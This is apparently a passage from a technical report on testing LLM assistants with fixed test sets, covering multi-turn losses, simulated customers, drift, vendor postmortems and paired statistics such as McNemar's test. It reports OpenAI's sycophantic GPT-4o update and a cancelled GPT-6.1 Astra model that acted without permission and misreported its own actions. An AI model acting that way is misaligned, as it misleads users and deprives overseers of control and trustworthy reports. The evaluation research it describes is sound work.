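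Better retrieval wouldn't remove the loss. Even when the system retrieved every supporting passage for both versions of a question, the conversational version scored 11.6 points lower. One model, Gemma-4-31B, lost only 0.7 points on average, but its results became much less consistent between runs.

Peart and colleagues tested whether models detect signs of distress in a conversation about everyday tasks such as planning a trip and working out a budget. They worked with three mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, and to decide what a good reply would be in each. The user gave the same five signs either together in message 21 or one at a time over the 21 messages. Across more than 7,400 conversations, four of the six models (Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) gave a good reply 26–59% of the time when the signs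 came together and 3–6% when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5 fell from 97% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 68% to 59%.

The comparison uses only the reply to message 21, so a model that had already suggested help and didn't repeat it could score badly. The combined message was also worded slightly differently from the five original sentences. When Peart and colleagues joined those sentences without editing them, all six models still gave weaker replies with the signs spread out.

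Customers also change their minds. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) looked at tasks that ten models solved in their original form but failed after the user had rejected a proposed change. The rejected content appeared in 446 of the 748 wrong responses. That count includes text in explanations, so some of those responses may only have mentioned the rejected proposal.

Scores on real follow-up questions suggest the same thing, though less clearly. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions from patients, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on first questions and 59.0 on the first follow-up. The follow-ups may have been harder questions, and there were no single-message versions of them to test this.

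Developers can reduce the loss. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training on the same kind of split tasks raised the multi-turn accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 44.7% to 71.7%. This fits the explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, where Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models misread what the user wants rather than lack the ability to do the task. Losses range from almost nothing to a third or more, so the retailer has to measure its own assistant, for example by running some of its items both as one message and as several.

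### Why recorded conversations stop fitting

A golden item can store a whole conversation as its input. The simplest way to test a new version of the assistant is to keep everything up to a customer's message and have the new version write the next reply, as OpenAI did with its ChatGPT logs. But the old version wrote the earlier replies, and they can affect the result.

Li and colleagues tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer by replacing all of them with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write the final answer again. On tasks with a clear right or wrong result, 303 of 595 failures became successes, and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. In a smaller control experiment with one model, the model did much better with the edited histories than when it was simply rerun with the original ones, so random variation doesn't explain the gains there. A stored history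 could therefore give the new assistant an advantage or a handicap that it wouldn't have with a real customer.

Alternatively, the developers can keep only the customer's messages and have the new version write all the replies. Suppose the old assistant asked for an order number and the customer answered "48213". The new version looks up the order without asking for the number, and instead asks whether the kettle arrived broken or broke later. The next recorded message is still "48213", which doesn't answer that question. If the conversation then goes wrong, the developers can't attribute the failure to the new version.

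Peart and colleagues avoided this by writing user messages that fit almost any reply, such as "make it less cheesy". They checked 750 user messages in 30 conversations. A language model flagged 55 as odd, but none was bad enough to affect the conversation. Such messages would be much harder to write for a support conversation in which the assistant asks specific questions.

Stored tool results create the same difficulty. If the old assistant looked up order 48213, the stored result is useful only if the new one looks up the same order. *Tokengeist* (2026), which replays recorded conversations between users and AI agents, generates up to eight versions of each tool call to find one that matches the record. It still had to add an instruction on 16–20% of the assistant's turns to make the model call a tool or write a reply, whichever the recorded assistant had done.

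Conversations can diverge even without a new version of the application. *FIGS* (2026) compared pairs of simulated conversations that started from the same scenario. The assistant behaviour that the test was meant to judge differed in 24% of pairs on one measure and 38% on the other. These pairs had diverged by about turn four of ten, on average.

Fixed multi-turn tests can also stop finding failures as models improve. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a fixed test set from February 2024 exposed almost no failures in models released within a year, while tests that adapted to each model's replies still exposed failures.

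### Simulated customers

Developers can replace the recorded customer with a language model that is given a goal and some background, such as "You want a refund for a broken kettle, order 48213". This simulated customer can answer whatever the new version asks. The test result then depends partly on how well the model imitates real customers.

In the τ-bench study, Zhou and colleagues tested the same agent, GPT-5.2, with the human participants and with 31 simulators. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the tasks easier. They gave more details at once and complained less than people did. When GPT-4o simulated the user, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. The agent did worse with four models trained to imitate people than it did with people. Zhou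 and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions. In a small experiment, a prompt based on these findings made one simulator more human-like in some ways but less human-like overall.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the model that simulated the customer moved GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also had people attempt 18 of these tasks. On tasks where GPT-4o succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people in the United States. On the hardest tasks, it never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded with 30.8% of people.

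This second difference is partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. They classed a task as hardest if GPT-4o had failed it in all five simulated runs. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so more simulated runs might have produced a few successes. The choice of tasks doesn't explain the fall from 60% to 39.0%. A single correction factor can't fix the simulated score either, because the error differed between groups of people. It was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent also succeeded less often (39.4%, compared with 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English).

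A simulator can also fail to portray its character. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a benchmark with simulated travellers, judged 7.7% of 8,115 conversations invalid because of the simulator. When GPT-6 Luna played a planner who writes concisely, it mentioned only 8.6% of the planner's needs, averaged over 19 tested assistants. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned 67.1% when it played the same character in a run with one assistant.

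Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Before using its simulator, the retailer could check it against logged conversations, comparing message length, how often customers leave out the order number, and how they react to a wrong answer. People in both studies were acting out instructions, so a real customer with a broken kettle and a party in two hours might be less patient than they were.

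### Changes in traffic, answers and components

A golden dataset that was accurate in January can be misleading by June. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists changing inputs, model updates and altered tool interfaces among the causes of failures after launch, but it classifies failures without measuring how common they are. The retailer needs a different check for each kind of change.

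**Traffic.** If the retailer starts selling electric bicycles, customers will ask about batteries, which none of the 200 items cover. The developers can detect such a change by labelling a random sample of requests by topic each month and comparing the shares. Suppose batteries account for 20 of 1,000 requests in January and 50 of 1,000 in June. The difference between 2% and 5% is about 3.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. With samples of 200 and the same shares, the difference would be only 1.6 times its standard error, which could easily be chance. If the developers compare 50 topics at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect two or three false alarms a month even when nothing has changed.

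The old public chats that Sheahan and Carroll used may have predicted agents' misbehaviour poorly partly because traffic had changed. The people in those chats may also have used AI differently from other users.

**Correct answers.** Suppose the retailer shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. What happens in the next test run depends on whether someone has updated the policy documents, the approved answers or both:

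| Policy documents | Approved answer | Assistant's answer | Test result | Customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated | Updated | 14 days | Pass | Right answer |
| Updated | Old | 14 days | Fail | Right answer |
| Old | Updated | 30 days | Fail | Wrong answer |
| Old | Old | 30 days | Pass | Wrong answer |

The last row is the most dangerous, because the score stays high while customers get the wrong deadline. Developers can link each item to the policy passage it came from, so an edit to the passage flags the item for review. This catches the problem in the second row but not the one in the fourth, where nobody has edited the document. To catch that one, someone who knows the current policy has to review the items and documents on a fixed schedule. For questions such as "Where is my order?", the item should store a database query instead of an answer, so the grader can look up the right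 answer when the test runs.

The company that supplies the model may update it, or an engineer may change the search index, while traffic and correct answers stay the same. The old test items are still valid in this case, so rerunning them regularly is a good way to detect the change. The developers should also record the version of every component and run each item several times, so that they don't mistake random variation for an update.

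Peart and colleagues saw a possible change in GPT-5.5, or in the service that provides it, when they repeated part of their experiment. For each model, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen new reply was stronger than an old one, minus the chance that it was weaker. For GPT-5.5 the result was +0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.10, so the difference could also be due to chance.

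If the grader is a language model, it can change too. To check for this, the retailer can save 200 old outputs with their grades and have the grader mark them again each month. If more grades change than between two runs on the same day, the grader has probably changed.

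## Product failures that release tests did not catch

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of real products that got worse after passing their release tests. The accounts cover seven changes in total.

### OpenAI's flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including new uses of customer feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell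 users what they want to hear.

OpenAI had tested the changes separately and then evaluated the combined model. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on stored datasets before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran a small A/B test, which compares the reactions of users randomly given the new version with those of users on the old one. Users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly mentioned sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive user feedback.

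After the release, ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, even though the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Someone who checked whether each rule in the Model Spec had a test could have found this gap without knowing anything about the update.

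Adding more items of the existing kinds would not have detected sycophancy, because a question like the retailer's "How do I return a damaged item?" gives an assistant little opportunity to be sycophantic. To measure sycophancy, the developers would need inputs such as "It's been 60 days, but I'm sure I can still get my money back, right?" and a grader that fails the assistant for agreeing.

### Why real users didn't reveal the problem

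An A/B test uses real traffic, so it avoids the sampling problems of a hand-picked dataset. The worse version still did better in OpenAI's test, because the test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and usage patterns. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also trained the updated model on the same kind of ratings, so good ratings in the A/B test were only weak evidence that it had improved in other ways.

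Suppose the retailer tests a new assistant on a random tenth of its customers. Thumbs-up ratings rise from 60% to 65%, while the share of replies that wrongly promise a refund rises from 1% to 3%. Customers who receive such a promise may well give it a thumbs up, since they won't learn it was wrong until the retailer refuses to pay. A larger A/B test would measure the rise in ratings more precisely but still miss the false promises. In an earlier statement quoted by 9to5Mac, OpenAI similarly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

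Many teams would like to skip A/B tests, which are slow, and rely on offline evaluations. In *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, an analysis from Spotify, Schultzberg (2026) concludes that offline evaluations can replace A/B tests only under strong assumptions, which are hard to verify and may stop being true. Noise also makes it hard to tell how well an offline score predicts online results. In Schultzberg's example, the offline score explains 60% of the variation in online results, but a simple estimate gives 24%.

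Random error in offline scores or online ratings makes the link between them look weaker. For instance, if only 63% of the variation in each measurement were real and the errors were independent, an offline score that truly explained 60% of the variation in online ratings would appear to explain only about 24% (0.60 × 0.63 × 0.63). A team could therefore abandon a useful offline test because its data were noisy. But even an offline score that predicted online ratings perfectly would not have helped OpenAI, because the ratings favoured the sycophantic model.

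### Anthropic's three server bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that made its Claude models less reliable in August and September 2025. The bugs were in the software that runs the models on Anthropic's servers:

- **Routing.** From 5 August, the system sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. After a routine change on 29 August to how the system spread requests across servers, the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour.
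- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context.
- **Token selection.** In late August, new code exposed a fault in the step that finds the most probable next tokens. It sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether.

The token-selection fault had been present for some time. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token occasionally disappeared at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to calculations that mixed two levels of numerical precision, fixed them, and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a second fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

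Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, then releases them to a small group. These checks did not reveal the decline, but users saw Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions and obvious syntax errors in code. On his blog, the software developer Willison (2025) quoted a notice from Anthropic that also mentions malformed responses and trouble with tool calls over 56.5 hours in late August.

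Anthropic found the bugs because users complained. Reports began in early August but were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, which Willison notes are often unfounded. Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August. The three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

According to Anthropic, the evaluations showed so little partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a programming test checks only whether the final code works, the model can write a faulty line, fix it and still pass. But a user watching it work sees the mistake and has to wait for the fix.

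A run of 200 items is also too small to reveal most faults that affect few requests. Suppose the retailer's assistant had used Sonnet 4, and misrouting added a 10% chance of a bad answer. Even in the worst hour, the run would include about 32 misrouted requests and three extra failures, so the pass rate would fall from 97% to about 95.5%. The developers could easily attribute that drop to chance. If they ran the tests on a separate server with its own routing, the bug would not affect the score.

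A fault that affects a small share of messages can still reach many users, because each user sends many messages. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected much more, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there.

In response, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software and added a test for unexpected characters. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the live system, which could reveal a routing error even with the old test questions if the system ran them often enough.

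### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, Claude Code users again complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, made while the underlying model stayed the same.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium effort. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. The tests had shown the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* nevertheless counts this among the problems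 that internal tests failed to catch.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's change of 26 March was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again on every later turn, leaving the model with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. The model seemed forgetful and repetitive to users, and it made odd choices of tools.

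The code passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

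On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to make the model less wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

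The account doesn't give the size of that evaluation or a margin of error, and running more evaluations produces more false alarms. Chance is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared in two models, but it is still possible because both models answered the same test questions.

An independent audit described by InfoQ supports parts of Anthropic's account. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model increasingly edited straight away instead of researching first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The audit did not establish the causes, but the symptoms fit the three changes.

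### More items, new measures and other states

| Change | Days before fix or rollback | What would have helped before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 4 | A measure of sycophancy, with inputs that invite it |
| Routing error | 30 | Running tests through the live routing |
| Corrupted output | 8 | A check for unexpected characters |
| Token selection | 9 | Tests at the affected batch sizes |
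| Lower reasoning effort | 34 | Better knowledge of what users preferred |
| Idle-session bug | 15 | A test that resumes an idle session |
| Length limit | 4 | A broader set of evaluations |

The day counts run from the start of each release to the first fix or the start of the rollback. Some fixes took longer to reach every platform or model. The last column is partly a judgement made with hindsight. For example, someone would have had to suspect that batch size mattered before testing the affected batch sizes.

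The usual remedy of adding test items clearly fits only the length limit. Even there, a broader test helps only if the team can distinguish a small real drop from noise. Airbnb's engineers face the same problem. *From weeks to a day* reports that when the real effect is 1% to 3%, much of what they observe is noise that more samples won't remove.

*Airbnb's Same-Day Bug Fix Pipeline for Prod LLMs* (ByteByteGo, 2026), a newsletter summary of Airbnb's work, reports that the same judge's scores varied by around 1% between runs on the same dataset. About three-quarters of the model-generated reference answers also changed when Airbnb regenerated them from identical inputs. Many of the new answers may have been equally good, but if a team replaces its approved answers between two test runs, a 3% drop in score may come from the new answers instead of the application. Doubling the number of test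 items wouldn't remove a shift that affects all of them.

To detect sycophancy and stray characters, the developers needed to measure something new. They could check for Thai characters in outputs from the existing test items, since any English question could trigger the bug. Measuring sycophancy takes more work because it also requires inputs that can elicit it.

The routing error, the token-selection fault and the idle-session bug depended on the state of the system when a request arrived. A test can supply the conversation history as input, but a stored history doesn't reproduce an hour without messages. Suppose a customer of the retailer describes a broken kettle, then returns 70 minutes later. A test script that replays the messages seconds apart will never trigger a bug that depends on the delay, however many such conversations the dataset contains. One item that moves the system's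 clock forward by an hour and then continues for several turns could trigger it, provided the developers test the same build that customers use.

Developers may also catch such a bug by reading the code. When Anthropic later had its models review the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

### The failures that tests stop

These accounts can't show how often release tests fail, because they include only failures that reached users and became public. A company whose tests stopped 97 of 100 harmful changes could publish three such accounts, and so could a company that made only three harmful changes and whose tests stopped none of them.

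Companies sometimes disclose failures that their tests caught before release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorized and one of how it reported its own actions. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and wasn't always honest about what it had done.

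At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress, not to block releases. It later promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to hold a model back, and in this case it did. This shows that release tests can stop a failure, but not necessarily that a golden dataset can, because the evaluations may not have used fixed inputs.

That same month, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to note that finding no failures in tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

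The companies wrote these accounts of their own failures, and outsiders can check only parts of them. For instance, InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic changed how it handled idle sessions mainly to save money. Many users recorded the symptoms and dates at the time, so these are easier to verify than the motives.

The retailer can collect the missing numbers for its own assistant. Its developers would record every change they rejected because of the golden dataset, check whether each fault was real, and list the other failures that customers reported after a release. If the dataset caught 12 real faults in a year and customers reported four others, it caught 12 of the 16 known faults, or 75%. The true share would be lower, because some customers would not report the failures they encountered.

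## What a fixed set does well: comparing two versions

Suppose the retailer's developers rewrite the assistant's instructions and want to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. They can test both versions on the same 200 questions. If the new version scores lower, the cause can't be harder questions, as it could be if each version had answered a different set. This comparison can be useful even if the questions don't represent real traffic, so the main weakness of a golden dataset matters much less here.

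### Why the same items give a sharper comparison

Statisticians call this a paired comparison. If A and B are the scores of the two versions, the variance of the difference is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is zero when the versions answer separate random sets of questions. It is usually positive when they answer the same questions, because both tend to do worse on the same ones. A positive covariance makes the measured difference more precise.

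The benefit of pairing depends on how similarly the two versions behave. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026), which compares models' results on original and altered images, pairing cut the variance to about a third for digital corruptions but barely helped for the most extreme alterations. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a model that solves half of HumanEval's 164 programming tasks. Without pairing, a difference between two models has to be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and averaging several answers per task as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

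The retailer can work out how many items it needs from a formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop at the usual 5% significance level:

n = 7.85 × variance of the difference on one item / (size of the drop)²

Suppose the new instructions break 3% of items and repair none, so the score falls from 97% to 94%. If the developers test both versions on the same items, the variance is about 0.029, so they need roughly 250 items. If they use separate items, it is about 0.086, so they need roughly 750 for each version. By comparison, estimating a 3% failure rate to within one point takes about 1,100 random requests. The paper's example needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference because it assumes that the two models' results differ more from question to question.

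### McNemar's test

The psychologist and statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for paired pass-or-fail results in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use an exact version of it to detect damage to language models. Suppose the retailer's two versions give these results:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
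| **Old version passes** | 182 | 12 | 194 |
| **Old version fails** | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Total** | 185 | 15 | 200 |

The score fell from 97% to 92.5%. McNemar's test uses only the 15 items whose result changed. If the new instructions made no difference, each of those items would be as likely to go from fail to pass as from pass to fail, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 15 tosses is:

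(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2^15 = 576 / 32,768 ≈ 0.018

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get 12, 13, 14 and 15 heads. Doubling the result, to allow for an equally lopsided split in the other direction, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.035. Kübler and colleagues look only for losses, so they don't double it. With five changed items, the two-sided p-value is at least 0.0625, even if all five broke.

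On large sets, the test can detect very small losses. Kübler and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions before and after lowering the numerical precision of part of its calculation, which saves memory. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.00002. They calculate that, for typical models and benchmarks, ignoring the pairing would make the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large.

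Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip, because unchanged items add nothing to the test. They ran the model ten times with some randomness on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose result never changed. Dropping those questions would have kept 86% to 89% of the flips that two lower-precision versions caused. Comparing versions on a trimmed set takes less compute, but the pass rate no longer describes performance even on the original benchmark.

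### What a significant difference supports

Because the developers picked the 200 items by hand, the p-value of 0.035 is evidence that the new version does worse on those items and that random variation is unlikely to explain the difference. If they had drawn the items at random from traffic, it would be evidence that the new version is worse across traffic. Wang similarly distinguishes claims about specific questions, which have to allow only for variation in the answers, from claims about general ability, which also have to allow for the choice of questions.

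The test doesn't measure the failure rate in traffic, where the change can even go in the opposite direction. Suppose 100 of the retailer's items cover rare topics that make up 10% of requests, and the other 100 cover popular topics that make up 90%. All 12 broken items are on rare topics, and all three repaired ones are on popular topics. If the items represent their topics well, the new version breaks 12% of the rare requests, or 1.2% of traffic, and fixes 3% of the popular ones, or 2.7% of traffic. About 750 more customers a day would get a good answer, even though the golden dataset shows a significant decline.

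A result that isn't significant doesn't show that a change was harmless. If four items broke and none improved, the p-value would be 0.125, but the developers should still read those four answers.

### Thirty cases that caught a harmful instruction

Commey tested whether instructions that look like general improvements help. The experiment had three tasks with 30 cases each:

- **Extraction:** turn text such as an invoice into JSON, a strict data format, with no other text around it.
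- **Document questions:** answer from supplied sources and cite them.
- **Instruction following:** obey rules about format and length, and refuse certain requests.

Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered all 30 cases once with each of five prompts, at temperature 0. The prompts were a plain baseline, the baseline with a short reminder to follow instructions, the baseline with generic rules added to the user's message, a full "improved" system prompt, and general guidance written not to conflict with the task. The table shows how many cases passed every automatic check.

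| Model and task | Baseline | Reminder | Generic rules | Full prompt | Non-conflicting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, documents | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, documents | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

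The generic rules cut Qwen's document score from 26 to 9. Commey doesn't report which cases changed, but McNemar's test would give a p-value below 0.001 for any pattern of changes consistent with those totals. Thirty cases were therefore enough to detect this loss, but too few to show whether Llama's fall from 19 to 16 was real, since the p-value for that change can't be lower than 0.25.

One person wrote the experiment's tasks, prompts and checks, and a program generated a third to a half of the cases from templates, so the cases aren't fully independent. The document checks look for citation marks and expected terms, so a correct answer without a citation fails. Some of the extraction gains came from a weak baseline that often put other text around the JSON. The results are weak evidence of how often generic rules harm other applications, but they show that a small fixed set can catch a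 large loss before release.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

A developer who looked only at Qwen's total would have missed that loss. Across the three tasks, Qwen passed 50 of 90 cases with the baseline and 48 with the generic rules, because it gained 18 extraction cases and nearly offset its losses elsewhere. The full prompt raised the total to 65 but lowered the document score from 26 to 16.

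Gains and losses can also cancel out within a single task. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 repeatedly rewrite the prompts for two smaller models and compared the results item by item. On 49 questions about whether a statement counts as hearsay in court, one model correctly answered eight questions it had previously gotten wrong but missed nine it had previously gotten right, for a net loss of one. In five of nine comparisons, the number of changed items was at least five times the net change.

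McNemar's test doesn't detect such cases, because it tests for an imbalance between gains and losses. With eight gains and nine losses, the p-value is 1, so the developers still need to read the changed items.

### False alarms from random variation

When Kübler and colleagues reran the same model with the same command, 1.3% of results flipped, and up to 2.8% flipped when they changed the hardware or serving software. At those rates, about three to six of the retailer's 200 items would change by chance. Fewer would probably change for an assistant that passes 97% of items, since it has fewer borderline ones, but a rule that blocked any release with even one newly failed item would still cause many false alarms.

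McNemar's test reduces this problem because random flips go in both directions about equally often. At the 5% level, it still flags up to about one harmless change in 20.

Comparing a new run with stored results can introduce a bias. Suppose developers add an item to their regression suite after it passes once, but it passes only 75% of the time. The next run has a 25% chance of failing even if nothing has changed. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of models that try to improve themselves, avoids this bias by using one set of runs to select problems and fresh runs to measure the baseline. The retailer should rerun the old version alongside the new one. It can also compare two runs of the old version to see how much results differ by chance, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls a null test.

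Averaging repeated runs helps too. In an example with 198 questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* calculates that sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

### Tuning to the test set

Developers who adjust an application against the same items for months can raise its score much more than its quality, partly because they keep the versions that score best. Suppose they write 20 versions of the instructions, each of which would answer 90% of similar questions correctly. Some versions will score above 90% on the 200 items by luck. If luck affected each version independently, the best score would be about 94% on average, even though that version is no better than the others. The effect is smaller when the versions fail on mostly the same items.

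Developers can also write instructions that fit particular test items. If "How do I return a damaged item?" fails, they might add a sentence that answers exactly that question. The test item then passes, but the change doesn't help a customer whose parcel never arrived.

Mitra and Mahmud measured the combined effect across 17 rewritten prompts. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the items used for tuning and 5.2 points on items not used for tuning. In a separate run, GPT-5 rewrote a prompt without seeing the 64 test items, and the score on them rose from 44 to 47. When GPT-5 received those items as feedback, the score reached 61.

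Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, found a larger gap. A program tuned the prompts of an agent that writes reports with citations, then chose the version that scored best on 24 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose by 0.202 on those tasks but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics. Nearly half of the winning prompt was memorized answers to training questions, but memorization didn't explain the gap, because the prompt gained only 0.090 even on the questions whose answers it contained. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing the prompt using few tasks and an inconsistent grader.

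Luck affects results less when the set is larger. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that changes accepted in the first round looked better than they were by an average of 9.1 points with 16 items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. Tuning also doesn't always create a large difference between results on the items used for it and results on other items. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) found only small differences between 150 medical notes used for tuning and 150 others, although it measured agreement between different prompts' outputs rather than their accuracy.

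The remedy is a held-back set of items that developers never use for tuning. The retailer could draw 200 new requests at random from its logs and run both versions on them only before a release. Rewordings of the same question have to stay on the same side of the split, or the developers could tune to a held-back question without seeing it. Lumer and colleagues went further and kept all tasks based on the same article together.

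A held-back set also becomes less useful with repeated use. If the developers read its failures and fix them, those items become part of the tuning set. If they use its score to choose among many versions, they again risk picking one that scored well by luck. In either case, they should draw new requests.

### Items collected from an old model's failures

Many teams build their golden datasets from past failures, which is a sensible way to check that fixes last. But if every item is a request that the old version failed, the set can't reveal anything that a new version breaks. Suppose the old and new versions each fail on 3% of requests, independently of each other. On this set, the old version would score 0% and the new one about 97%, even though customers would get just as many bad answers from either.

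Updates can break answers that used to be right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open-weight models. Five updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points, but each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 HumanEval tasks that the old version had solved.

Choosing items that the old model was unsure about would find only some of these losses. Sheng and Lu used low confidence to predict which right answers an update would break. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored between 0.74 and 0.84 on one multiple-choice benchmark, but only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval.

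Losses may be less common when a new model is much stronger. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) found that most changes on a benchmark of software repairs came from newer models solving problems that older ones had failed. The retailer can't assume its next update will be like this, so its dataset should also include a random selection of requests that the current assistant answers well.

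## Finding failures outside the fixed set

Comparing two versions on the retailer's 200 items can't reveal a failure that none of the items triggers, however carefully the items are chosen. To find such failures, the developers have to add inputs. They can have a program search for messages that fail, have a language model write new questions around known failures, collect test cases while they edit the instructions, or replay real conversations. Chunk Coverage also lets them generate questions for policy chunks that no test has retrieved.

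### Evolving messages that fail

Testing every combination of language, tone, topic and typos soon becomes impractical, and many combinations cause no trouble. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, built a tool that concentrates on combinations similar to those that have already gone badly. It works a little like breeding:

1. The program picks 20 random combinations of features and removes values that don't fit together, such as a type of cuisine in a request for a car repair shop.
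2. A language model writes a message for each combination, with some example messages as a guide.
3. The program sends each message to the application, and a judge scores the reply from 0 (bad) to 1 (good).
4. The program takes combinations with low scores, swaps features between pairs of them and changes a few features at random.
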